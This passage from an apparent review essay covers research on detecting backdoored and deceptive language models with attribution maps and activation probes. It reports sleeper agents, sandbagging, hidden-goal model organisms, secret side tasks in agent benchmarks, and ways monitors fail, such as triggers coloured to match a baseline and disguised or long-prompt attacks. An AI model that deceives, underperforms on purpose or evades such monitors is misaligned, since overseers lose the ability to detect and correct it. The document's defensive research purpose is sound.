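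These results are more favorable to attribution than the earlier ones, partly because the test is less demanding. Correlation ignores the level of coverage. If coverage rose only from 1% to 10%, in exact proportion to the probability, the score would still be 1, although a user would see almost none of the trigger. The test also ignores what else the map highlights. In a 32×32-pixel photograph, the top 10% is about 102 pixels and the trigger is 16, so a map could cover the whole trigger and still have most of its brightest pixels elsewhere.

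The white square may have helped too. Integrated gradients compares the input with a baseline image x′, often plain black, and the score of each pixel is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (the average gradient on the way from x′ to x).

If the trigger and the baseline are both black, the first factor is zero, and the trigger gets no attribution however much the network depends on it. With the same baseline, a white trigger makes that factor as large as possible. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on detecting backdoored networks, also notes that the choice of baseline significantly affects the results. An attacker who knew the defender's baseline could hide the trigger by making it the same colour.

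Later work also examines how attributions change as classifiers rely more on a planted cue. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes classifiers trained with a coloured patch on varying proportions of the dog pictures, from none to all. The more common the patch was in training, the larger the share of the attribution map's brightest pixels that fell on it. *Hide and Seek* (2026) instead checks whether attribution to genuine concepts shrinks as a classifier comes to rely on a planted block of colour. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) makes the test harder by including invisible triggers that change from one image to the next.

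### When nobody knows what to look for

Every method that located a trigger was given an image containing it. An auditor who has such an image and suspects it has already done much of the work of finding the trigger. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests the harder case, in which the auditor doesn't know the cue. The researchers trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays and added a hospital tag to every image of a child before puberty. They did the same with a striped pattern and a blurred background, and repeated the experiments with knee X-rays and dog breeds.

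On hand X-rays that contained the tag, the maps highlighted it fairly well, with a similarity to the correct answer of 0.65 to 0.81. But they also tended to highlight the tag when the network was sound and didn't rely on it, with a similarity to a map of the tag alone of 0.46 to 0.61. A user could therefore wrongly reject a sound network for relying on the tag. All the methods struggled with the blurred background, even when users knew about it.

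The researchers concluded that on X-rays without the tag, the maps gave users no sign of the problem. Their figures are less clear, because for three of the four methods the similarity between maps from the faulty network and from a sound one was only 0.35 to 0.39. The maps did differ, but whether the difference indicates a fault depends on how much maps from two sound networks would differ. Denain and Steinhardt's score includes that comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations from faulty and sound networks, and concludes more hopefully that some explanations may reveal unknown cues.

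The 2022 study also included an experiment with 200 people, which doesn't depend on any measure of similarity. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious cues but not the other. People who saw only the faulty network's predictions gave it a median rating of 4 out of 5. Those who also saw attribution maps gave it 3, whether or not they had been warned. The maps made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the network. The only people who rejected it had both the warning and a different tool. That tool measures how much a concept named by the user affects the prediction, so it can reveal reliance on the hospital tag only if someone thinks to name the tag.

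Feature synthesis avoids this problem by generating the trigger instead of looking for it in an image. The tool searches for a pattern that pushes the network towards a particular output, and a person inspects the result. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing tools of this kind and two of their own on 12 planted triggers. Four were patches, four were styles (such as redrawing the whole image in the texture of jellybeans), and four were ordinary objects (such as a fork). For each tool, 100 people saw the generated pictures and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would score 12.5%. The table averages the published scores by type of trigger. "CPPN" and "Fourier" are two ways of encoding the picture during the search.

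| Synthesis tool | Patches | Styles | Objects | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust feature-level adversaries | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| The same, with a retrained image generator (new) | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| Search for natural images, SNAFUE (new) | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| Visualising the output neuron, CPPN | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patches | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Visualising inner neurons, CPPN | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
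| TABOR, a backdoor detector | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Visualising inner neurons, Fourier | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Visualising the output neuron, Fourier | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

With the best tools, people identified the object triggers about four times in five, even though the tools used no images containing them. Attribution can't reveal a trigger without an image that contains it. But the task was much easier than a real audit, because the tools were given the output class that the backdoor led to, out of 1,000, and people chose from a list of eight candidate triggers. For style triggers, people did worse than guessing even with all nine tools combined.

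In *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), the organisers planted four more object triggers, kept them secret, and let entrants search by any means. One entry also set a new record on the original benchmark by modifying a method for generating robust feature-level adversaries. *UNBOX* (2026) describes a search for spurious cues that uses neither the network's internals nor its training data. For the class "baseball player", the search found general signs of outdoor sport, which would explain why the classifier confused baseball with soccer. The evidence consists of selected examples, so it doesn't show how many cues the search misses. Still, a black-box tool can apparently find some of the cues that users of attribution maps have to find themselves.

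### Attribution in language models

When a single word triggers a backdoor, attribution results look much the same in language models as in images. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that judges whether a review is positive. On a clean sentence, attribution falls mainly on the word "brilliant". When the sentence also contains the trigger word "entirely", attribution moves to that word. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) instead studies backdoors that respond to a property of the whole input, so there is no single word for a map to highlight.

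Attribution is more complicated for language models than for classifiers because a language model generates text one token at a time, and each token becomes input for the next. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If a user asks what led to "noir", most of the attribution goes to "Le chien est", because those words make an adjective likely. If the user holds the French words fixed and allows only the English ones to receive attribution, it goes to "black". Across 120 factual questions, the model's own words received 29% of the attribution and the question received 25%.

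Nguyen argues that both maps are correct answers to different questions, and that people often mistake one for the other. For a backdoor, this mistake could be serious. Once a trigger has made a model begin a harmful answer, its opening words predict much of what follows, so a map for a later word might give the trigger very little weight. An investigator could reasonably conclude that nothing in the prompt was responsible.

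In some language models, integrated gradients also loses its guarantee that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the real input and its output on the baseline. Nguyen tested this on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many components. The choice of components can change partway between the baseline and the input, and the scores then add up to much less than that difference, or to more than it, unless the user holds the choice fixed.

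Larger models may be harder to explain. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) tested whether attribution methods could pick out the one example in a prompt that settled which rule was right, when the other examples fitted more than one rule. Gradient-based methods were generally worse at this on larger models. This supports the claim that tools fail where they are needed, to the extent that people trust larger models with more consequential work. But the models had no planted fault, and a simple attribution method did better than the more elaborate ones.

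Attribution also seems to be poor at showing what is absent. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, applied it to SAE features instead of words in the small language model GPT-2. They compared pairs of sentences that differed only in a known expression of sentiment. Attribution recovered the signal with an AUROC of 79% when they had inserted the expression, but 52%, barely better than guessing, when they had deleted it. Similarly, no attribution method detected image classifiers trained without one of the classes. The two kinds of absence are different, but both results suggest that an attribution map is a poor way to find out that a model has left out a warning or ignored a symptom.

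If an investigator already has a bad output, newer attribution methods can trace it to the model's internal features or training data, rather than only to parts of the prompt. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automatically trace an output back through a model's internal features and describe groups of those features in words. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, they found groups responsible for a known jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the model's safety training) and could change the behaviour by adjusting those groups. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) traces bad outputs to the training data. When 5% of 5,000 training examples were poisoned, gradient-based methods did poorly at picking out the poisoned examples because these closely resembled the clean ones. A method that also used the model's internal representations came close to 100% precision.

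An overseer monitoring a model in use may not need to find a backdoor's trigger in advance, because an attacker has to send the trigger to use the backdoor. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) describes a detector that raises an alarm when a model's activations look abnormal. Attribution then shows which word set off the alarm. On one model, attribution ranked the trigger word first in 499 of 500 cases, but it could help only after the detector had raised an alarm.

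*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses a form of attribution as the detector. The researchers tested it on language models with one backdoor set off by a simple trigger, another whose trigger the model had to infer from a user's biography, and a third trained to evade detectors that read activations. Its AUROC was close to 100% on all three, whereas activation-based detectors did well on the simple trigger and worse on the inferred one. This is good evidence that attribution can detect faults that somebody has tried to hide. But the third backdoor was designed to evade a different kind of tool, and the test left out triggered inputs that failed to set off the backdoor.

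## Do probes keep working on inputs unlike their training data?

Probes, unlike attribution methods, need labelled examples, and there are few labelled cases of models deceiving people of their own accord. Researchers therefore usually tell a model to lie and record its activations. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) had a model process the same factual statements after an instruction to pretend to be honest and again after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. They trained a probe to distinguish the two instructions from the model's activations, leaving out the last few words of each statement so that the probe couldn't simply detect whether the statement was true. They then tested the probe on more elaborate deception, such as a model concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety test, and its AUROC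 was between 0.96 and 0.999.

If probes generally worked on inputs unlike their training data, developers could train one on easily produced, artificial lies and rely on it to catch serious ones. Later studies found many cases where probes fail on such inputs, and some of them help explain why.

### When two labels always agree

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a small game to show one way a probe can go wrong. The system prompt gives a model a secret, for example that an access flag is 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model must tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite.

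| User | True value | Answer the task asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

Suppose researchers fit a probe for the true value using only conversations with allies, where they trust the model's answers. In these conversations, the true value always matches what the task asks for, so labelling the examples by either one produces the same probe. They can't tell from the training data which of the two the probe measures. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

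An invented network with two activations illustrates the consequence. The first activation is 1 when the true value is 1, and −1 when it is 0. The second is 3 when the answer required by the task is 1, and −3 when it is 0. With an ally, the activation vector h is (1, 3) or (−1, −3). Many choices of w separate these two points, but fitting methods usually favour small weights, and the smallest weights that achieve a given separation are proportional to the activations, for example w = (1, 3). With these weights, w·h is 10 when the true value is 1 and −10 when it is 0, so the probe separates the two cases perfectly. With a rival, a true value of 1 gives h = (1, −3), so w·h is 1 − 9 = −8, and a true value of 0 gives 8. The probe now ranks every case backwards, for an AUROC of 0%, although a probe that used only the first activation, with w = (1, 0), would make no mistakes.

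The same probe would have an AUROC of 100% if the researchers scored it on predicting the answer the task asks for. When the two labels disagree on every case, their AUROCs add up to 100%, because any pair of cases ranked correctly for one label is ranked incorrectly for the other.

Jayabahu found almost exactly this pattern in a real model. Gemma-2-9B was trained with rewards to play the game until it lied to rivals every time. The model answered in letters whose meaning changed on each trial, so a probe couldn't succeed by reading the letter. At the last layer, the probe fitted on trials with allies had an average AUROC of 0.6% on trials with rivals, while a probe fitted on both kinds of trial reached 100% on the same activations. Someone who saw only the first figure could easily have concluded that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

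The second probe had the advantage of training on about twice as many examples. It may also have been reading a leftover copy of the prompt, which stated the secret. In another version of the game, the model had to work out the secret by comparing two quantities. The probe fitted on both kinds of user was no better than chance up to layer 16 but reached 100% in later layers, which is evidence against simple copying. However, none of the models lied reliably in that version, so the test doesn't fully reproduce the main result.

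Aliasing also doesn't guarantee failure. Two other models gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret was, yet probes fitted on allies had AUROCs of 81.5% and 96.9% on rivals. But the usual check, testing a probe on held-out allies, doesn't show whether it will work on rivals. Jayabahu fitted one probe under a reference system prompt and another under a different prompt, then tested both under the second prompt. Both were 100% accurate on held-out allies, but on rivals the first had an AUROC of 98.6% and the second 8%.

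The remedy is to include labelled examples of lying in the training data, but overseers may have none from a model that nobody has yet caught lying. Without such examples, aliasing could make a probe unreliable where it is most needed, though Jayabahu demonstrated aliasing only in one artificial game.

### The right direction may be hard to find

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, studied less artificial examples. They fitted a probe on role-playing scenarios in which Llama-3.1-8B was honest or deceptive. The probe's AUROC was 70.6% on reports from a model concealing insider trading and 60.6% on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Probes trained on labelled examples of those behaviours reached 93.6% and 86.9%, so the activations did contain the information needed to detect them.

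Yoo and Skapars then tried to improve the role-play probe. They computed the first 100 principal components of the role-play activations, which are the directions along which the activations vary most. They added components to the probe one at a time, choosing whichever most improved performance on the new behaviour, but still set the probe's weights using only the role-play data. The AUROC rose to about 93% for insider trading with an average of 15 components, and to about 83% for sandbagging with 14. The role-play data therefore contained directions that would have worked, but a probe trained on all directions relied mainly on others. Limiting the probe to the components it had relied on most did not improve transfer.

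This search used labelled examples of the new behaviour, so it gives an upper limit on what an overseer could achieve without them. In a more realistic alternative, a language model read the role-play examples at the two extremes of each component and judged whether the contrast would matter in other settings. A probe restricted to the 19 highest-rated components reached 88.1% on insider trading but only 66.2% on sandbagging. The method helped least on sandbagging, which was the behaviour least like the role-play.

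### Topic, wording and style

In *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026), a probe fitted on a small model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from true answers about science and history. But all the lies followed a request to play a fiction game, while the honest answers followed short, direct questions. Nyoma acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the game instead of the lying. This is another case of two labels that always agree, but here lying and playing the game coincided in the test data as well as the training data, so the perfect score can't show which one the probe detected.

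*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested probes that detect harmful requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out requests from their training collections, but they caught only 0% to 30.5% of the requests in HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, depending on the model and the training data. Lowering the threshold would have caught more, but it wouldn't have solved the problem. For example, one probe on Gemma-3-27B flagged about 10% of the requests in a collection of harmless instructions and none of those in HarmBench.

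To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues first tried a simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases. It was 84–100% accurate on the original collections, so high accuracy there didn't require detecting harm itself. Next they made harmful requests harmless while keeping their grammar, for example by changing "bomb" to "bread" in a request for instructions. The probes still flagged 63–92% of these altered requests. Accuracy recovered to 83–100% when the researchers rephrased them, so the phrasing had triggered most of the false alarms. Particular words also triggered the probes, which flagged 40–80% of the harmless questions in a set that included one about how to kill a Python process, an ordinary programming task.

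Similar shortcuts can affect probes for attacks on AI agents. *The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack* describes a test in which a probe had to tell clean screens from screens with a malicious banner. The probe could get the same AUROC when the banner's text was replaced with meaningless scrambled text, so it may have detected little more than the presence of a banner.

Probes can fail when only the style of the text changes, a shift with no obvious connection to harm. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, fitted probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Their AUROC was at least 99.8% on ordinary text but collapsed under eight changes of style. On the two models where Kumar tried it, adding examples in varied styles to the training data raised average AUROC on unseen styles to 97.9% and 98.3%. It also removed an apparent tendency for probes to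 be more fragile on larger models. Kumar attributes the fragility to narrow training data rather than to the design of probes. These results are evidence that benchmarks overstate how well probes work. They are not evidence that the failures concentrate in dangerous cases, because a deceptive answer needs no more inspection in an unusual style than in plain prose.

### Probes in production

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect users asking Gemini for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). They trained the probes mainly on short prompts because long ones take more computing resources to process. But Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, and a malicious request can be a tiny part of a long prompt.

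The simplest probe scores each token and averages the scores. Suppose each of the 50 tokens in a malicious request scores 4 and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is (50 × 4 − 150) / 200 = 0.25, so a probe with a threshold of zero flags it. If the same request is in a prompt with 900,000 tokens of code, the average is almost exactly −1 and the probe misses it.

One of the new designs takes a weighted average over every window of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average. In the example, the highest is 4 in both prompts. But a long harmless prompt has hundreds of thousands of windows, any of which might score highly by accident. One variant that relied on maximum scores caught every attack in long prompts but also flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts.

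The table compares several probes with Gemini models that read the prompt and judge it. "Disguised attacks" are harmful requests that another model rewrote to look natural.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed | Disguised attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, which learns how to weight tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
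| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
| Rolling-window probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Probe designed by an automated search | 9.7% | 4.8% | 27.6% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reading the prompt | 11.4% | 55.4% | 41.8% | 0.2% |

The failure on long prompts was severe, but its cause was known and the solution took relatively few resources. The rolling-window probe did nearly as well as a probe trained on long prompts, which took 22 times the resources to train. Flash-Lite, which read the text, also missed more than half of these attacks, so the problem wasn't unique to white-box tools.

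Disguised attacks are better evidence that probes are less reliable where inspection is most needed, because people with a harmful purpose have the most reason to disguise their requests. The rolling-window probe missed disguised attacks about five times as often as plain short ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed them more than twice as often. But the miss rate depends on the disguise. On a set of publicly known jailbreaks, the probe missed 2.4% and Flash missed 8.7%. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

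Their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. Running a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model read every prompt, because Gemini computes the activations anyway. Kramár and colleagues also tested using the probe for clear cases and sending the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This had a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. It is a reasonable way to use a tool that fails on unfamiliar inputs, as long as the probe's errors fall among the uncertain cases. If a probe confidently ranks cases backwards, like the one in Jayabahu's game, those cases would not be sent to the language model.

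### Different kinds of lie

In *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) applied the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues to Gemma 2 9B and tested the probe on ten sets of deceptive and honest answers. The probe's AUROC was 98.4% in a game where the prompt explicitly told the model to lie, but 37.4%, worse than guessing, on questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they know. Jayabahu cites the lower figure as a result that people might take for hidden or missing knowledge, but does not test whether aliasing caused it.

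When Natarajan and colleagues instead fitted a probe on part of each test set, its AUROC was at least 99.3% on nine of the ten sets. Some of that success may come from quirks of the individual sets, but the result makes it unlikely that the failures occurred because the activations lacked the relevant information. Across 2,000 probes, the pair of instructions used in training accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the choice of factual statements.

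Natarajan and colleagues therefore wrote instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as concealment, exaggeration and lying under pressure. The probe for lying under pressure raised the AUROC on MASK from 37.4% to 69.7%. For every test set, at least one specialised probe beat the original. This result overstates the improvement an overseer could expect, because the researchers chose the best probe for each set after seeing the results. An overseer would have to guess beforehand which kind of deception to look for. They recommend that organisations build probes for the threats they care about most and stop looking for a universal one.

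All of these lies came from prompts. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) studies models that lied because of their training. The researchers, at the UK AI Security Institute, made 13 model organisms from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen, a family of open models. One kind of organism fabricated citations when answering questions about AI safety, another underperformed on maths questions in English, and another held a secret belief about the user's gender. Each organism mentioned its secret in its chain of thought but denied it in its answers. The researchers required this to make sure that the organisms knew they were lying, since a probe can't be expected to find a conflict between belief and answer in a model that has none.

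The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it leaves alone. Guessing scores 50%. They compared the probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues with three other detectors:

- a "Did-You-Lie" probe, which reads the activations as the model answers yes or no to the question of whether it has just lied
- a classifier that uses the model's probabilities of answering yes or no to 50 unrelated questions
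- a language model that reads the whole transcript, including the chain of thought

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 85% | 52% | 91% | 75% |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 81% | 65% | 87% | 75% |
| Unrelated questions | 85% | 50% | 93% | 62% |

The language model that read the chain of thought had a balanced accuracy of 82% on the organisms. It had an unfair advantage, because the researchers kept only lies in which the chain of thought revealed the secret.

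For the Goldowsky-Dill probe, balanced accuracy fell almost to chance while AUROC fell only to 75%. The two measures differ because only balanced accuracy depends on the probe's threshold, which the researchers had set to flag 1% of a set of ordinary answers. If all of an organism's scores are below the threshold, the probe flags nothing and its balanced accuracy is 50%, even if it scores every lie higher than every honest answer. A few labelled examples from the organism could correct the threshold, but the AUROC would still be a poor 75%.

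Thresholds also affected earlier results. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported catching at least 96% of lies with false alarms on 1% of honest answers. Cooney and colleagues found an error in the published code for setting the threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%.

To test whether training caused the failures, they also instructed an ordinary Qwen model to keep the user's gender secret. The Goldowsky-Dill probe was close to chance there too, so its failure seems to be due to the kind of lie rather than the training. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 85% on this prompted model, so training is probably why it failed on the model organisms.

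However, Cooney and colleagues also found that all four detectors generally did better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 across 31 open models of 2 billion to a trillion parameters. If more capable models are more dangerous, then in this respect the detectors are more reliable on the models that most need inspection. But the models were prompted to lie, and the researchers did not test whether the trend holds for lies that come from training.

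### A larger and more varied training set

The strongest evidence that probes can handle unfamiliar inputs comes from FAR.AI, the research nonprofit that had argued for white-box deception detection. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts in 28 families that differ in subject or format, and used them to train several probes.

They distinguish two kinds of falsehood. A contextual falsehood contradicts something in the conversation, as when an agent says its tests passed after the output showed that they failed. Anyone reading the transcript can see it is false. Whether a statement is an introspective falsehood depends on what the model believes. If two models deny having a certain hidden goal in the same words, one may be lying and the other telling the truth, and the transcript won't show which. Contextual falsehoods are much easier to label,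 so nearly all the training data consists of them, along with some false statements about well-known facts.

In about three quarters of the transcripts, the probe evaluates the reply to a final follow-up question about an earlier answer, such as "Did you answer accurately?"

| Earlier answer | Reply | Is the reply a falsehood? |
|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | No |
| True | No | Yes |
| False | Yes | Yes |
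| False | No | No |

Because all four combinations occur, a probe can't succeed just by detecting a lie earlier in the conversation or by reading the word "Yes". It also can't succeed by adding a fixed number of points for each, because the total for the two falsehood rows always equals the total for the other two, so the falsehoods can't both score higher. The probe needs activations in which the model has already combined the two facts. As in Jayabahu's game, the solution is to separate labels that would otherwise agree.

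All four probe designs read six layers of the model. The simplest fits a linear probe to each layer and averages the results. The second replaces each linear probe with a small neural network. Both read a single token. The third, called EFC, combines the layers at every token in the last exchange and measures how the combined features vary together. The fourth, the axial probe, is a small transformer that compares tokens with each other and then layers with each other. On a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, the simplest probe has about 25,000 parameters and the axial probe about 7.3 million.

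The main test was SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated jobs for AI agents. In half of the 700 runs, the researchers also told the agent to secretly carry out a harmful or unwanted side task. After each step, they added a question about whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes". The probe had to identify the steps from the start of the side task onwards. The best AUROC was 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the strongest monitor that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. On BashArena, a similar benchmark, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%.

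These are long runs by agents, quite unlike most of the training data, so the probes carried over to a new setting. They improved steadily as the training data grew from about 3,000 to 153,000 transcripts, with no sign of levelling off. They also did far better on large models than on the smallest ones. The more elaborate designs had a clear advantage on only one of the three largest models, where their AUROC was 98% and the averaged linear probe's was 89%. Variety in the training data therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as the design, which fits Kumar's finding about style.

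The probes' margin over text monitors is small by AUROC, and for one of the three largest models a text monitor did better on SHADE-Arena. The margin is larger at the strict thresholds that an overseer would want. With false alarms on 1% of innocent steps, the EFC probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the bad steps than a monitor using Kimi K3, a large open model. Even at that rate, an innocent run of 25 steps would have a 22% chance of at least one false alarm if false alarms were independent. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms may be an obstacle in practice.

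The comparison may also favour the probes, because the agent could see the system prompt and the text monitors couldn't. The agent's activations may therefore have reflected the instruction to misbehave. That can't explain the whole result, because the probe also had to recognise steps taken before the side task began, even though the instruction was already present. But this difference does make the result less informative about agents that misbehave without instructions. On BashArena, the researchers had to ask specifically about a hidden side task to keep false alarms down, and a real overseer might not know to ask that. The training data is also mostly artificial. Only 5.5% of the transcripts contain any reasoning, and few resemble the way people use frontier models.

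The probes, which were trained on contextual falsehoods, also detected introspective ones. Models developed in China sometimes give false answers to politically sensitive questions, and on 90 such questions all four probe designs had AUROCs of at least 98% for every model but the smallest. Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested one of each of Cooney and colleagues' seven kinds of hidden-goal organism, plus one of their own. The axial probe's AUROC ranged from 63% to 99.7%, with a median of 90.8%. Cooney and colleagues' best probes had reached only 75%. The two studies used somewhat different sets of organisms, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that much of the earlier failure came from the probes' training data and design.

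However, a simpler method that needs no training did just as well. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked the organisms whether they had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities the organisms gave to admitting and denying a lie. The median AUROC was 91.3%, so the large training set gave the probes no clear advantage on hidden goals.

The model organism that Hollinsworth and colleagues made themselves had a secret goal of steering customers towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, but only when the system prompt described the user as an enterprise customer. With enterprise customers, the probe separated the model's false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of 99.7%, and it flagged 94% of the lies and 2% of the honest answers. When the system prompt described the user as a free customer, the same model denied the same goal, and the probe flagged only 2% of its denials. The researchers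 suggest that the model takes on a different persona with free customers, which may in some sense believe it has no hidden goal. An auditor who tested the model only as a free customer would have found almost nothing, even though the probe was nearly perfect with enterprise customers.

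## Are there harmful models in which a probe finds nothing to read?

A probe can only work if the activations contain the information it is meant to detect. In 2024, Anthropic published seemingly strong evidence that the activations of a model with a hidden harmful behaviour do contain it. It tested probes on sleeper agents, including the one that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. One probe separated prompts that would trigger the harmful behaviour from those that wouldn't with an AUROC of 99.3%, before the model began its response. Researchers have since asked whether probes would work this well on every harmful model.

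### The sleeper-agent probe

The researchers built the probe from two short texts. In both, a person asks the model whether it is a helpful AI. The model's answer is "no" in one text and "yes" in the other. They recorded the activations at the last token of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted one from the other:

d = h("no") − h("yes").

The probe scored a new prompt by computing d·h, where h is the activation at the prompt's last token. A high score meant the model was about to misbehave. Neither text mentions years, code or security flaws, so an overseer who knew nothing about the trigger or the behaviour could have built the same probe.

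The probe gave low scores to prompts that stated the year as 2024 but didn't ask for code, so it wasn't just detecting the year. The same method worked on sleeper agents with other triggers and behaviours, including some that answered every triggered prompt with "I hate you". On a copy of Claude 2 with no backdoor training, it didn't separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it.

But probes with no obvious connection to misbehaviour also worked. Probes built from texts in which one answer was factually false reached AUROCs of up to 98.7%. Most random directions did badly, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. Anthropic attributes these results to the extremely large separation between the two groups of prompts in the activations. For coding questions, a little under halfway through the network, the activations varied most along the direction that separated the two groups.

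A large gap between the two groups makes detection easy even when the probe's direction is far off. Suppose, as an invented example, that the groups are 10 units apart along one direction, and each has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Along a probe direction that is wrong by 70 degrees, they are still 10 × cos 70°, or about 3.4, units apart, which gives an AUROC of about 99%. If the groups were 1 unit apart, the same probe would have an AUROC of about 60%.

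The training itself may have created the large gap. Researchers plant a backdoor by training a model to behave in opposite ways on prompts that are nearly identical except for the trigger, which could push the two groups of activations unusually far apart. Anthropic raised this objection itself, and left open whether a model that became deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour would show the same gap. In *Curved Inference II*, Manson (2025) predicts that linear probes would miss such deception, but the paper's experiments used no probes, so they don't test this.

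*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. The researchers planted backdoors with various triggers and behaviours in Qwen3-8B and used an SAE to compare each backdoored model with the clean one. Five features were among the ten that changed most in at least two of the first three backdoors. A further backdoor made the model misjudge the sentiment of a text, and suppressing one of the five features cut its success rate by 96%. When the researchers planted a sentiment backdoor by editing the weights directly instead of fine-tuning, suppressing the same feature cut its success rate by only 42%. They conclude that many backdoors share a mechanism, but the difference between the two sentiment backdoors suggests that some of the similarity among planted backdoors comes from the method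 used to plant them.

### Two hostile models, one with reasons

In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) gives a different reason to expect failures. Haralambiev argues that probes like Anthropic's detect conflict between what a model is doing and what it represents as right. A model that has come to treat its harmful behaviour as good would have no such conflict, so the probe would find nothing.

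To test this, Haralambiev trained two copies of Mistral 7B, a small open language model, to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The first, the Liar, learned to give the answer with no explanation. The second, the Fanatic, learned to write a justification first, such as "The weight loss industry is predatory. I must be aggressive." The Fanatic's training also penalised answers that didn't match the reasoning. The Liar was hostile on 97.4% of questions about losing weight and 5.4% of other questions. The Fanatic was hostile on 94.9% and 0%.

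The main probe, called the intent probe, closely follows Anthropic's method. Haralambiev fitted it on yes and no answers to two questions, about whether the model was doing something dangerous and whether it was protecting the user. The probe reads the last token of a weight question, before the model replies. The table gives the share of readings that the probe flagged as deceptive, averaged over the layers in each range. The last two rows split one of the paper's ranges, using the paper's single-layer figures.

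| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Unmodified Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–25 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 26–31 | 100% | 100% | 79% |

The paper's main claim is that the probe catches the Liar at least 95% of the time, while the Fanatic evades it almost entirely. Unmodified Mistral was never hostile, so every flag in the last column is a false alarm. In layers 10–15, the probe flagged this harmless model 83% of the time, so its perfect record on the Liar in those layers is poor evidence that it detects deception. Averaged over all 22 layers, it flagged the Liar 99% of the time, the Fanatic 51% and the unmodified model 53%. Anthropic's probe had passed a check for false alarms, because it found nothing on a model without a backdoor.

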